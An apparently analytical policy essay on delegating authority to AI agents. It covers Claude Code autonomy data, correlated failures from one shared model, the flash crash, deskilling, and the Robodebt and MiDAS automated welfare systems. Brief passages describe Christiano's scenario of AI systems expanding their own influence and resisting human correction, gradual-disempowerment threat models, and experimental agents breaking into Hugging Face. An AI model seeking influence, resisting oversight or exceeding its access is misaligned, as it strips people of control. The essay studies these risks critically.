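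The median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, counted from when the agent started work until it finished, asked a question or was stopped by the user. The 99.9th percentile of turn length, however, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January. The increase was smooth, without jumps when Anthropic released new models. This suggests that better models were not the only cause, and that users were also learning to trust the agent and giving it more ambitious work. The 99.9th percentile fell somewhat after mid-January, perhaps because the number of users doubled within weeks.

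People with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code act without their approval in about 20 per cent of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in more than 40 per cent. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9 per cent of turns compared with 5 per cent for newer users. Anthropic infers that they had moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but they may also have given the agent harder work, and an interruption rate, like an override rate, doesn't measure how many errors people miss.

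In the sample from other companies' agents, 73 per cent of actions appeared to involve a person in some way, and 0.8 per cent appeared to be irreversible. Anthropic treats the 73 per cent as an upper limit because Claude sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, but people may also have reviewed some work later, where Anthropic could not observe it. Even 0.8 per cent is about 8,000 irreversible actions in a sample of one million, though some of them may have been tests.

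Anthropic concludes that there is a "deployment overhang", in which models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It compares the longest Claude Code turns, at around 42 minutes, with METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could complete tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Anthropic acknowledges that these figures measure different things, since METR's is the time a person needs for tasks that the model succeeds at in half of its attempts, and a model may finish five hours of human work in 20 minutes. Usage by Anthropic's own staff is better evidence for the overhang. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled while average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3. However, these users are experts at the company that makes the product, and the company profits if customers let agents do more.

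Independent evidence also indicates that companies limit how much agents do without human involvement. Stein cites a survey of practitioners by Pan and colleagues (2025), in which 68 per cent of those deploying agents typically allowed at most ten steps before a person intervened.

Access has been expanding faster. The AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which the Government Office for Science drew on, graded more than 1,000 finance-related MCP servers on a five-level scale.

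| Level | What the server lets an agent do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read a trusted source | Share prices |
| 2 | Read and analyse without restriction | Research for a company merger |
| 3 | Prepare the way for actions | Managing logins |
| 4 | Act within limits | Cryptocurrency transfers |
| 5 | Act without restriction | Operating a computer |

The share of new servers at levels 4 and 5 grew, most sharply between June and July 2025. The AI Security Institute calls these "autonomy levels", but Stein points out in the later and larger study that tools define what an agent can do, while its autonomy depends on how people configure it.

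Stein's figures show the trend continuing. Tools that change something, such as a file or a bank balance, rose from 27 per cent of downloads in November 2024 to 65 per cent in February 2026. The number of servers that could make payments grew from 47 to 1,578 between January 2025 and February 2026. But software and IT servers still accounted for 90 per cent of downloads, and many of those may have come from developers trying things out. The data also exclude companies' private tools, which probably matter more in banks than in software start-ups.

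Adoption was therefore uneven by early 2026. A minority of firms used AI, while programmers used agents intensively. Users were connecting agents to more powerful tools but mostly kept a person involved. Later Anthropic research reported that the average Claude Code user used it for 20 hours a week, which is a lot for one product in one occupation. An average for the whole economy would hide the difference between programmers and other workers.

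### Mistakes in planning for high capability

A finance ministry that assumes capable agents will raise output immediately will expect extra tax revenue too early. Suppose that agents could raise an economy's output of £1,000 billion by 5 per cent if every firm used them well, and that the government collects 40 per cent of output in tax. The government would eventually gain £20 billion a year. But if only firms producing 30 per cent of output use agents, and those firms have achieved half of the possible gain, it would gain £3 billion a year. Revenue could fall at first, because firms deduct the cost of software and reorganisation from taxable profits before they see the benefits.

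The same ministry might make the opposite mistake. If it expects agents to replace millions of workers soon, it may introduce a tax on agents to make up for lost income tax. In an economy where firms already hesitate to use agents, the tax would raise little money and slow adoption further.

A government that sees an agent handle invoices almost perfectly might also retrain bookkeepers for other careers too early, and firms that still need bookkeepers would then struggle to recruit them. Waiting until every firm uses agents would be a mistake too. Stein notes that changes are already visible in the market for entry-level software developers, where agents are most common. A government could use job advertisements and payroll records to see which occupations are changing, well before it could from general adoption figures and more reliably than from test scores.

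The timing of regulation is harder, because some rules should depend on capability and others on use. A regulator can't write good rules for agents in hospitals before it knows what hospitals will let them do. If it guesses, it may require a person to approve every action, and hospitals will have to keep that procedure even if another kind of check works better. Anthropic opposes such requirements, arguing that they add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument, but a clerk who approves payments in batches of fifty illustrates it.

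Rules for developers need to be in place before AI agents are widely adopted. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI's risks appear when people deploy it, not when they develop it. Yet the OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were experimental models in a test environment. The argument would still hold if an agent with tools counted as "deployed" even during a test, but then a serious accident could happen while most firms have never used an agent.

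Planners can also wrongly conclude from small economic effects that the technology is weak. In the Information Commissioner's "agents in waiting" scenario, a government that attributed low use to weak agents might pay for more AI research, when clearer liability rules would do more good. It might also stop preparing for deeper delegation just before the barriers to adoption fell.

### Whether a slow start can end suddenly

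In the logistic curve drawn through the Census figures, the share of firms using AI rises by at most about nine percentage points a year. Even the rapid phase of electricity adoption took around two decades. AI adoption could catch up suddenly only if something changed for many organisations at once.

Whether that happens depends on how similar their barriers are. The accounting firm gains £6 per invoice from using an agent with full review, before paying for integration. Suppose 100 such firms face integration costs spread evenly between nothing and £20 per invoice. Thirty would use the agent, and 40 would if costs then fell by a quarter. But if all 100 firms faced costs between £6.50 and £7.50, none would use it at first, and all of them would after the same fall. Costs could be this similar in a profession where everyone uses the same old software, or where one law requires a person to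 sign everything.

Something similar happened in medicine in 2020. Video calls had worked for years, but the pandemic gave doctors and patients an urgent reason to use them, and the US government relaxed its rules on which remote appointments it would pay for. The US health department's *Medicare Beneficiaries' Use of Telehealth in 2020* (2021) reported that remote appointments under Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older people, rose from about 840,000 in 2019 to 52.7 million in 2020.

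The slow period could end much faster if nearly every organisation already uses agents but lets them do little. A firm whose agents already draft every payment can let them pay by changing a setting, whereas a firm with no agents has to choose a product, connect it to its systems and train its staff. Claude Code, for example, asks users to approve each action unless they choose otherwise. If a supplier changed such a default, many customers could give their agents more autonomy overnight without discussing it.

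Narayanan and Kapoor's argument still implies a limit on how far a catch-up could go. Changing a setting would leave laws and contracts as they are, and a company that has to pay for its agent's mistakes has reason to reverse the change after the first expensive one. A rush is most likely where these limits are weak and a competitor seems to be gaining from unsupervised agents.

If agents were adopted faster, people would have less time to learn how to supervise them. An office that has checked an agent's drafts for five years knows which suppliers' invoices the agent tends to misread. If another office buys the same agent and lets it pay invoices unsupervised within a month, its staff will discover those errors only after the payments have been made.

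## Moderately capable systems given wide authority

A council that lets a cheap agent pay its bills might waste a few thousand pounds a month. Moderately capable agents would harm a whole society only if their errors were very numerous or happened together, the people checking them missed those errors, and taking the work back was expensive.

### Small errors at volume

If nobody reviews the invoice agent's work, it sends out about 30 wrong payments a month, so 10,000 offices using similar agents would send out about 300,000. Suppose each wrong payment costs an average of £200 after the office has recovered what it can. Together the offices would lose £60 million a month, but each would lose only £6,000 and might save three times that in wages. Clerks make mistakes too, so the cost of delegating is the difference between what the agent's errors cost and what the clerks' errors would have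 cost.

Agents can also increase the number of errors by increasing the amount of work that gets done. An energy company whose staff could send 500 debt letters a month might send 20,000 once an agent writes them. If 3 per cent go to people who owe nothing in both cases, the number of mistaken letters rises from 15 a month to 600. A team that could handle 15 complaints a month would leave most of the 600 unanswered.

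### One model in 10,000 offices

Suppose each of the 10,000 offices has a 1 per cent chance each year of a serious agent failure, such as an agent starting to pay every invoice twice. If the offices use unrelated systems, the number of failures follows a binomial distribution with mean *np* = 100 and standard deviation √(*np*(1 − *p*)), which is just under 10. In about 95 years out of 100, between 80 and 120 offices have a failure.

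If every office uses the same model, and a fault in it affects either all of them or none, the average is still 100 failures a year, but each year has a 99 per cent chance of no failures and a 1 per cent chance of 10,000. The standard deviation is *n*√(*p*(1 − *p*)), or about 995.

| | Average failures a year | Standard deviation | Chance of a year with none | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
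| Unrelated systems | 100 | 10 | Practically nil | Practically nil |
| Five models, 2,000 offices each | 100 | 445 | 95% | 1 in 10 billion |
| One shared model | 100 | 995 | 99% | 1% |

Real offices fall between these cases, because they give the same model different data and permissions. If ρ is the correlation between any two offices' failures, the variance is *np*(1 − *p*)[1 + (*n* − 1)ρ]. A correlation of 0.01 raises the standard deviation from 10 to 100. Criminals can increase the correlation, since a forged invoice that fools one office's agent will probably fool the others. Using a second agent as a reviewer can also increase it if that agent runs on the same model and misreads the same invoices.

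Simultaneous failures also take longer to repair. If the country has enough technicians to fix 200 offices a week, they can repair each of 100 scattered failures a year within days, and the offices lose at most 100 weeks of normal service in total. If all 10,000 offices fail at once, the last one waits 50 weeks and the average one 25, for a total of 250,000 weeks. A shared failure has only a 1 per cent chance of happening each year, but the expected loss is still 2,500 weeks a year.

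The shared model will probably look safer than unrelated systems until it fails. When the systems are unrelated, about 100 offices a year have an accident that the others can learn from. The shared model has a 90 per cent chance of going ten years without an accident, and officials may take an accident-free decade as a reason to remove the remaining checks.

### Simple programs in the flash crash

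On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes in what is called the flash crash. The trading programs involved followed fairly simple rules and were not AI agents in the modern sense, but they could buy and sell without a person approving each order. Staff of two US regulators, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), gave their account in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

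MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reports that worries about European debt had already made traders nervous, and buyers were scarce. At 2:32 p.m. a mutual fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-Mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500 share index) worth about $4.1 billion. The company set the program to sell at 9 per cent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

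High-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought many of the first contracts and soon began reselling them. This raised the trading volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In a simplified model, if each contract the program sold led to *m* trades in the next minute, it would then sell 0.09*m* more. If *m* exceeded about 11, its selling would accelerate even without new sellers.

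The E-Mini fell about 3 per cent in four minutes. High-frequency traders then passed contracts among themselves, trading over 27,000 in 14 seconds but adding only about 200 to their holdings. The price fell another 1.7 per cent before an automatic safeguard at the exchange stopped trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, prices steadied and then rose.

The trouble had meanwhile spread to individual shares. Many trading firms had programs that paused when prices moved too far, a sensible precaution for each firm. But so many paused or withdrew at once that some shares had almost no buyers. Over 20,000 trades went through at prices at least 60 per cent above or below those of minutes earlier, including some at a penny and some at $100,000. Although the firms did not all run the same software, their programs failed together because they reacted to the same prices.

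Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues studied the transaction records and found that high-frequency traders kept to their usual pattern as prices fell. In an earlier version of the paper, they concluded that these traders did not trigger the crash but made prices more volatile. In *Crash Cart*, a statement he made as a CFTC commissioner, Chilton (2010) also held that no single culprit was to blame. Others have since pointed to deliberate market manipulation as well.

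The fund company had made a similar sale within the previous year, using a combination of manual trading and programs that took account of price and time. Selling the first 75,000 contracts took more than five hours then, compared with 20 minutes on 6 May. The market was calmer during the earlier sale, so the method may not explain the whole difference, but the company could clearly have chosen a slower method with more human judgement.

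The crash did little lasting damage. It briefly erased about $1 trillion in market value, according to CNN Money's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), but most of it returned the same afternoon, and the exchanges cancelled the most extreme trades. An exchange can cancel trades because it records all of them and has authority over all the traders. If ten thousand offices paid the wrong people, no comparable body could reverse the payments.

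### Fading checks and skills

A person reviewing an agent's work could catch many errors before they do harm, but managers may not notice when the review stops working. If a clerk gradually stops reading the payments an agent submits for her approval, she will reject fewer of them, and her manager might conclude that the agent has improved and raise its spending limit.

People may also lose the skill they need to check the work or resume doing it themselves. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can become cancer. AI software can highlight suspicious spots on the screen. *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (Zhou, 2025) reviews a Polish study by Budzyń and colleagues of how well doctors did without the software after they had begun using it in some other examinations.

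The study covered 1,443 colonoscopies that 19 experienced doctors did without AI at four centres, 795 in the three months before the centres introduced AI and 648 in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma fell by 6.0 percentage points, from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5 points). The number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy did not change.

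Zhou cautions that the two groups of patients may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for. The later group did include more men, but men have adenomas more often, so this difference makes the result more striking. The study did not report how long doctors spent examining the bowel, and a busier schedule could also have lowered detection.

A Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. The researchers counted the examinations that found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres.

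| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, the less experienced doctors did about as well after losing the software as they had before getting it. The experienced doctors' results hardly changed, though the confidence interval includes a fall to about 23 per cent. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the two studies may be compatible. The Polish doctors were still using AI in other examinations when the researchers measured their unassisted work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped, so any loss of skill might be temporary.

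Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, rates the Polish result as a "signal", meaning it rests on a single study or a weak design. Other work on colonoscopy is more reassuring. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* interprets longer-term data as showing that doctors kept learning. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that doctors who trained with AI later performed better without it, but the study compared only six doctors.

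Even if the Polish result is right, the software could be worth using. Zhou cites a meta-analysis of 44 trials in which AI raised adenoma detection from 36.7 to 44.7 per cent. If doctors gain eight percentage points with the software and lose six without it, patients benefit overall as long as doctors use it in more than 43 per cent of examinations. However, Budzyń and colleagues suggest that such trials may overstate the gain, because doctors used to AI may do worse in the unassisted comparison group.

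These doctors had all learned to examine a bowel before they had AI. The loss could be bigger when an organisation stops training people for work it expects agents to do. An accounts office that hires no junior clerks for ten years will have few senior clerks who can tell whether an agent's payments are right.

Withdrawing an agent becomes expensive once the staff it replaced have left. Suppose a council's agent makes errors costing £30,000 a month, and clerks would do the work properly for £25,000 a month more than the agent costs. While the clerks are still there, the council saves £5,000 a month by going back to them. Once they have left, it might have to spend £400,000 on recruitment, training and new software, which would take 80 months to recover. The council may therefore keep an agent it would have rejected after a trial.

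### Christiano and *Gradual Disempowerment*

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, described how similar failures could add up to a catastrophe in *What failure looks like* (2019). He thought the usual picture of a powerful, malicious AI surprising its creators was probably wrong. In the first part of his essay, machine learning makes people much better at getting what they can measure. But measures can improve when the underlying problem doesn't. Police can lower reported crime, for instance, by discouraging people from reporting it. As society relies more on such measures, people gradually lose the ability to correct its course.

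The second part is more sudden. Christiano argues that training can produce "greedy" patterns of behaviour that expand their own influence, much as competition favours firms that grow. These patterns could come to dominate important systems. He imagines society reaching a point where it couldn't recover if many automated systems failed together. A war or natural disaster might then set off a chain of failures. In an interview with AXRP (2021), an AI safety research podcast, he gave the example of delegating work to 100 billion AI workers. He said people couldn't undo that because the system as a whole would be more powerful than they were and could stop them.

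*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) extends the first of these ideas to society as a whole. It argues that economies, states and cultures serve people's interests partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems need people to function. Employers need workers, who then have money to spend. Governments need taxpayers, soldiers and officials, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. A culture that destroys the people who practise it tends to die out. If AI did most of this work, people would lose leverage even if every AI system did what its owner asked.

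In this account, competition drives the transfer of authority to AI. A firm that insists on strict human oversight loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that relies on human soldiers and officials falls behind its rivals. Firms and workers also stop investing in skills they expect AI to replace, which makes replacement more likely.

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that a remedy in one part of society can weaken another. If AI takes most jobs, for example, a government could tax the AI companies and pay everyone an income. But citizens would then depend on the state for money, and the state would no longer need their taxes. Kulveit and colleagues compare this with countries that live on oil revenue, which tend to be less responsive to their citizens. In the milder outcome, people are rich but have little influence, and in the worse one they can't afford land, energy or food.

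Kulveit and colleagues propose detecting the process by tracking the share of major corporate decisions made mainly by AI and the amount of money that AI systems spend unsupervised. Both measure delegation, and neither would necessarily rise when a more capable model appears.

### Which steps need very capable systems

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, "gradual" refers to the pace of AI improvement. Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't require a sudden jump in capability, though they expect AI systems to eventually outcompete people at almost everything. The earlier steps toward disempowerment require much less capable systems.

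| Step | What the systems must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Errors at volume or in many offices at once | Work well enough that organisations use them |
| Review becomes nominal | Be right often enough that people stop looking |
| People lose skills | Do one task well enough that people rely on them |
| Withdrawal becomes expensive | Do enough of the work that staff leave |
| Organisations pursue what they can measure | Improve the measured figure |
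| Careful firms lose to careless ones | Cost less than people, counting only the losses that the firm bears |
| Most people lose their income from work | Do nearly all paid work better or more cheaply |
| States no longer need their citizens | Run much of the economy, administration and security forces |
| Systems expand their own influence | Plan and adapt in pursuit of it |

The first six steps could happen with moderately capable systems, and together could cause large accidents and leave agents running services that nobody can easily take back. The last three would be harder to reach with such systems. An agent that gets three invoices in 100 wrong still needs people to correct it, and those people earn wages, pay tax and can go on strike. A world that gives moderately capable systems wide authority could therefore be expensive and fragile for a long time without people permanently losing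 control of it.

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) is less clear about this. It lists the AI competence needed for a gradual loss of control as "variable", since lesser disruptions can weaken society until a critical event causes a catastrophe. Yet its pathway begins with AI capable enough to spread widely and ends with people unable to afford basic needs because they have lost their jobs. The pathway draws on a scenario of gradual disempowerment. Weak systems could plausibly cause the accumulated disruptions but could hardly take over most of the economy's work.

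*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) also criticizes the final steps. It examines the scenarios of Kulveit and colleagues and a similar account by Atoosa Kasirzadeh, and finds that both assume uninterrupted technological progress. If progress stalled while agents still needed people to correct them, the argument about states and incomes would be much weaker, but the danger of shared errors and lost skills would remain.

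The comparison with oil states is also open to question. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one, so established institutions can evidently survive when a government gets a large income from something other than its citizens' work. But Norway still needs people to work and serve in its army, so it is only a partial test of what would happen if a state needed them for almost nothing.

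### Whether firms correct themselves

A firm that gives a poor agent too much authority should lose money, and then either take the authority back or lose business to more careful rivals. This does happen. Zhou reports that her own endoscopy unit tried an AI detection system for three months. Doctors found adenomas in 40.1 per cent of examinations with the system and 41.8 per cent without it. The difference was not statistically significant, and the unit did not keep the system. The unit already measured how well its doctors did, and the short trial was easy to end.

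This kind of correction works best when the firm bears its own losses and sees them soon. The accounting firm that covers every loss spends £14 per invoice with full review, including losses from errors the clerk misses, and £41 without review. A rival that skipped review would have to charge more or go bankrupt. But a firm whose clients bear nine-tenths of the losses spends £6.80 per invoice with review and £5 without. A firm that skips review can then undercut a careful one by £1.80, while its clients' losses rise from £7.20 per invoice to £36.

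Those clients could eventually notice and leave. A household that gets a debt letter by mistake never chose the company's agent, and may have no practical way to make the company pay for the error.

Firms also learn little from rare losses. Suppose that a firm saves £20,000 a year by not keeping staff who could take over from its agent, but runs a 1 per cent yearly risk of a failure costing £5 million. The expected loss is £50,000 a year, which is more than the saving. But if the firm has only £500,000 in assets, it can't lose more than that, so its own expected loss is £5,000 a year. Going without the staff is then profitable for the firm, and its creditors and customers bear the rest of the risk. If all such firms use the same model and would fail together, there is a 90 per cent chance that none of them fails within ten years. In that case, each ends the decade £200,000 better off than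 a rival that kept the staff, and some of those rivals may have closed.

Competition over speed can have the same effect. If clients choose the first broker who quotes a price, a broker who waits three minutes for a person's approval will lose to one who doesn't, even if the faster one makes more mistakes. This pressure is weaker where errors are frequent and the firm pays for them. In the invoice example, a firm that bears every loss would stop reviewing only if speed were worth more than £27 per invoice. Kulveit and colleagues' claim that careful firms become uncompetitive is therefore more convincing for very capable systems, or where other people pay for the mistakes.

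Regulators can sometimes correct problems that firms leave alone. Five weeks after the flash crash, the SEC approved a rule that paused trading in a share for five minutes if its price had moved 10 per cent in the previous five. The crash had happened in public, and the exchanges had records of every trade. Wrong payments scattered across 10,000 offices would be much harder to see. A regulator would have to collect error reports from many of the offices, and those that barely checked their payments would have found few errors to report.

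## Delegation in public administration

If a tax office's AI agent keeps sending people wrong bills, they cannot switch to another office the way customers can leave a company. Government agencies can also impose penalties and take money from people's wages, so software acting for an agency may hold more authority than most companies could give it.

### What an office can hand over

An office that handles benefit claims can give any step of the process to software and keep the rest. When a woman loses her job and applies for unemployment benefit, the office gathers facts, such as her past wages and why she left. It applies rules, such as a limit on savings, and uses discretion where the rules leave room, perhaps to decide whether she had a good reason to miss an appointment. It then issues a decision with legal force, and if she objects, someone hears her appeal.

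Automating an early step in a decision can determine the outcome of later steps. If software wrongly records that a claimant resigned when her employer dismissed her, the rules may exclude her from unemployment benefits. An official who signs the refusal without phoning the employer will not catch the error.

The political scientist Michael Lipsky used the term "street-level bureaucrats" for officials who deal with the public and have real discretion over individual cases. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how computers replaced many of these officials in two Dutch agencies. The officials who awarded student grants once had great freedom. They sometimes gave a girl less than a boy because she could sew her own clothes, and one department head saw a student arrive by car and decided that the student could pay for his own education.

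In the 1960s, the agency's first computers stored records and printed letters. Automating one step forced the agency to standardise the steps before it, and the computers gradually took over assessing applications. By the early 1980s, officials were still formally responsible for each application, but in practice they pressed a button to accept the computer's decision.

| Kind of office | Human part in each case | Who shapes the outcome | Student grants |
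|---|---|---|---|
| Street-level | Full | Caseworkers | Officials judge each student's need |
| Screen-level | Partial | Production managers | Staff type in forms and the computer decides |
| System-level | None, unless someone objects | System designers | Students enter their own data and other agencies supply the rest |

The handling of speeding fines changed faster. Until 1990, a Dutch police officer could let a driver off with a warning, and a prosecutor could reduce the fine if a road sign was missing. A new law then moved most traffic offences out of the criminal courts. Cameras recorded the speed, a central computer sent a fixed fine, and prosecutors could no longer take missing signs into account.

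Bovens and Zouridis argue that this kind of automation moves discretion to the people who design the system. A program can't apply a vague term until somebody defines it. The designers of the student grant system, for example, had to turn the rules on travel expenses into code, and a court later rejected their interpretation. When a designer misreads a rule, the error affects every student rather than only one caseworker's cases.

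They expected the change to go furthest in large, centralised agencies that apply "if this, then that" laws, and left open whether it would reach work such as nursing or policing. AI agents could extend the change further, since they can read a claimant's letter and produce a plausible judgement, whereas older programs needed the information entered in fixed fields.

### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme tried to recover welfare overpayments dating back to 2010–11. The Department of Human Services developed the scheme, and the government started it in 2015 to save money. According to a summary of the official inquiry, the *Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*, the scheme relied heavily on income averaging, which as used was neither accurate nor lawful.

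Benefits depended on what people earned each fortnight, but the tax office held annual figures. Where fortnightly figures were missing, the system spread the annual income evenly over the year. Suppose a student earns $2,000 a fortnight for half the year and nothing for the other half, when she claims a benefit. Averaging makes it look as if she earned $1,000 in every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar above $150, she appears to have received $425 too much in each of 13 fortnights. The system would demand $5,525 from someone who owes nothing. (The benefit rule is invented.)

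Averaging does no harm to people with steady wages. An expert who reported to the commission explained in Austaxpolicy that it was unlikely to work for people without standard full-time hours, particularly students, because the academic and tax years don't coincide. These people are also the most likely to need benefits for part of a year.

Before Robodebt, a compliance officer's job included investigating discrepancies and contacting the person concerned, so the officer might have noticed errors. The commission found that the scheme's online phase had "no meaningful human intervention in the calculation and notification of debts" (quoted in AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of Robodebt*, 2023). Recipients instead had to gather the facts themselves, which meant finding payslips that were sometimes years old.

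Under the Robodebt scheme, the Australian government raised A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people (Mortgage Business, *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude*). It recovered more than A$750 million from 381,000 of them (The New Daily, 2023).

The error rate is harder to state. Bushell-Embling (2017), in *Ombudsman slams Centrelink debt system*, repeats a press figure of 20 per cent, or about 4,000 of the 20,000 notices sent each week. Computerworld's *Ombudsman* (2017) reports that the acting Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigated the system that year, criticised its planning and testing but thought it could calculate debts accurately. That may be true when recipients supplied correct fortnightly figures, but it is weak evidence of accuracy when they didn't. All A$1.73 billion of the debts was wrong in law, although some recipients may really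 have been overpaid.

### MiDAS

The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) accused people of fraud as well as of owing money. From October 2013, it looked for differences between the wages employers reported and what claimants told the state's unemployment agency. In *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan describes what happened next.

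MiDAS sent claimants a questionnaire and gave them 10 days to reply online or 14 by post. If they did not reply, it found them guilty of intentional fraud. If they did, certain multiple-choice answers led to the same finding, even if they indicated that they had not meant to mislead anyone. The program could not judge intent, although the offence depended on it. It usually made its decisions at night, then sent the notices and demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. Claimants had 30 days to appeal. If they neither appealed nor paid, MiDAS asked the tax authorities to divert their refunds, and the agency could then take part of their wages.

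Patti Jo Cahoo stopped claiming benefits in June 2013. The agency posted a questionnaire to her online account in May 2014, and she did not answer. A year later MiDAS charged her $7,095 plus a $28,380 penalty. She admitted deleting some of the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming benefits.

The agency wrote the decision rules, called logic trees, and a contractor coded them. A consulting firm had advised the agency to have an examiner review MiDAS's recommendations, but the agency let the system decide many cases alone. The state later acknowledged that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan (2024).

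Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported that an early state review of some of the cases found 93 per cent of the fraud findings to be wrong. The full review covered 62,784 findings that claimants had not appealed and appeared in the Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

| How the agency decided | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
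|---|---|---|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| By computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

That makes about 44,000 wrong findings, or 70 per cent. Including the cases that went to appeal, the agency had accused 49,910 people.

Most people whose fraud findings the state reversed had received money they weren't entitled to, but had not intended fraud. MiDAS had therefore often identified a real overpayment but wrongly classified it as fraud. In other cases it was wrong about the overpayment too, because it spread wages evenly over three months, much as Robodebt spread them over a year. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) gave an interim count that traced 72 per cent of reversals in the staff-assisted cases to this practice.

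The figures don't show how many accusations investigators dropped, so the 44 per cent can't be used to work out the share of errors they missed. Suppose MiDAS referred 100 cases like those it decided alone, 85 wrong and 15 right. If investigators confirmed all 15 right ones and 12 of the wrong ones, about 44 per cent of their findings would be wrong, even though they had stopped 73 of the 85 errors. But the result would be the same if MiDAS referred stronger cases, about 44 per cent of them wrong, and investigators confirmed them all without stopping any errors.

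### How long correction took

Robodebt faced heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the government kept averaging incomes until November 2019, according to APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024). A court ruled the scheme unlawful that year, and the government agreed to a A$1.2 billion settlement in 2020. The royal commission reported in 2023, eight years after the scheme began.

Michigan stopped sooner, ending automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. Its backlog of unemployment appeals had peaked at more than 26,000 that April, according to the state auditor's work reported in FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016). Compensation took much longer. The Michigan Supreme Court ruled in *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022) that victims could sue the state for damages. The Michigan Attorney General's *Class Action Settlement Approved by Court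 of Claims* (2024) announced final approval of a $20 million settlement more than ten years after MiDAS started. Carr's *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (2024) reports that about 3,000 people share it.

Even a claimant who followed the rules could wait months for a correction. The agency told Grant Bauserman in December 2014 that he owed $19,910. He objected in time, but the agency took his tax refund the following June. It did not agree that he owed nothing until September, and it then returned the money.

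### How a capability scale would rate them

Robodebt's central mistake was a simple division calculation, and a lawyer quoted in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* points out that Robodebt wasn't technically an AI system. The federal court called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence". Neither program could have read an invoice, so both would sit at the very bottom of a capability axis, well below the agent that gets three invoices in 100 wrong. A planner who watched only for better models would have considered them minor.

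On the delegation axis, however, both systems reached the top level of the OECD scale, because within one function they acted with no human involvement. Both could impose debts, and MiDAS could also impose penalties and start collecting the money. A profile of either agency would have shown deep autonomy and wide access with almost no effective oversight.

These cases show that governments will give wide authority to software that hardly works, and that a wealthy democracy with courts, auditors and an ombudsman can take years to withdraw that authority. The programs were rule-based, so their error rates can't be used to estimate how often an AI agent would be wrong.

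### Legal limits and human signatures

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent, and decisions that national or EU law authorises with suitable safeguards. The last exception matters most for governments, because a parliament can pass such a law. Germany's administrative procedure act permits a fully automated decision only if a legal provision allows it and the decision involves no discretion. But discretion can be hard to see once a designer has turned it into a rule, as happened with the Dutch travel expenses.

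The EU's General Data Protection Regulation restricts significant decisions based "solely" on automated processing, and courts have had to decide how much human involvement takes a decision outside that rule. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled on a case about SCHUFA, a German agency that scores how likely people are to repay loans. SCHUFA calculated the score and a bank decided on the loan, so each could say that the other had made the decision. The court held that the score itself is an automated decision if the lender draws strongly on it. The same year, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled against Uber in a case about drivers whose accounts it had shut down, because the staff involved had played little more than a symbolic part. European courts will therefore examine whether a human had a real part in the decision, at least when someone brings a case.

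The UK has since loosened its version of the rule. Its Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 allows most fully automated decisions if people can contest them and get a human to intervene.

Requiring an official's signature gives the official formal authority, but real authority may stay with the software. One reason is the cost of employing enough staff to check each decision carefully. If officials had been required to sign each of Robodebt's 20,000 weekly notices, the department would have needed about 270 full-time staff to spend half an hour checking each one, but only 18 to spend two minutes.

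The procedure can also favour agreement with the computer. Under the consultants' proposal in Michigan, an examiner would have needed a manager's approval to disagree with the computer, but not to agree with it. Michigan's staff also used the same logic trees as MiDAS, so a conscientious employee who followed them would have reached the same wrong answer.

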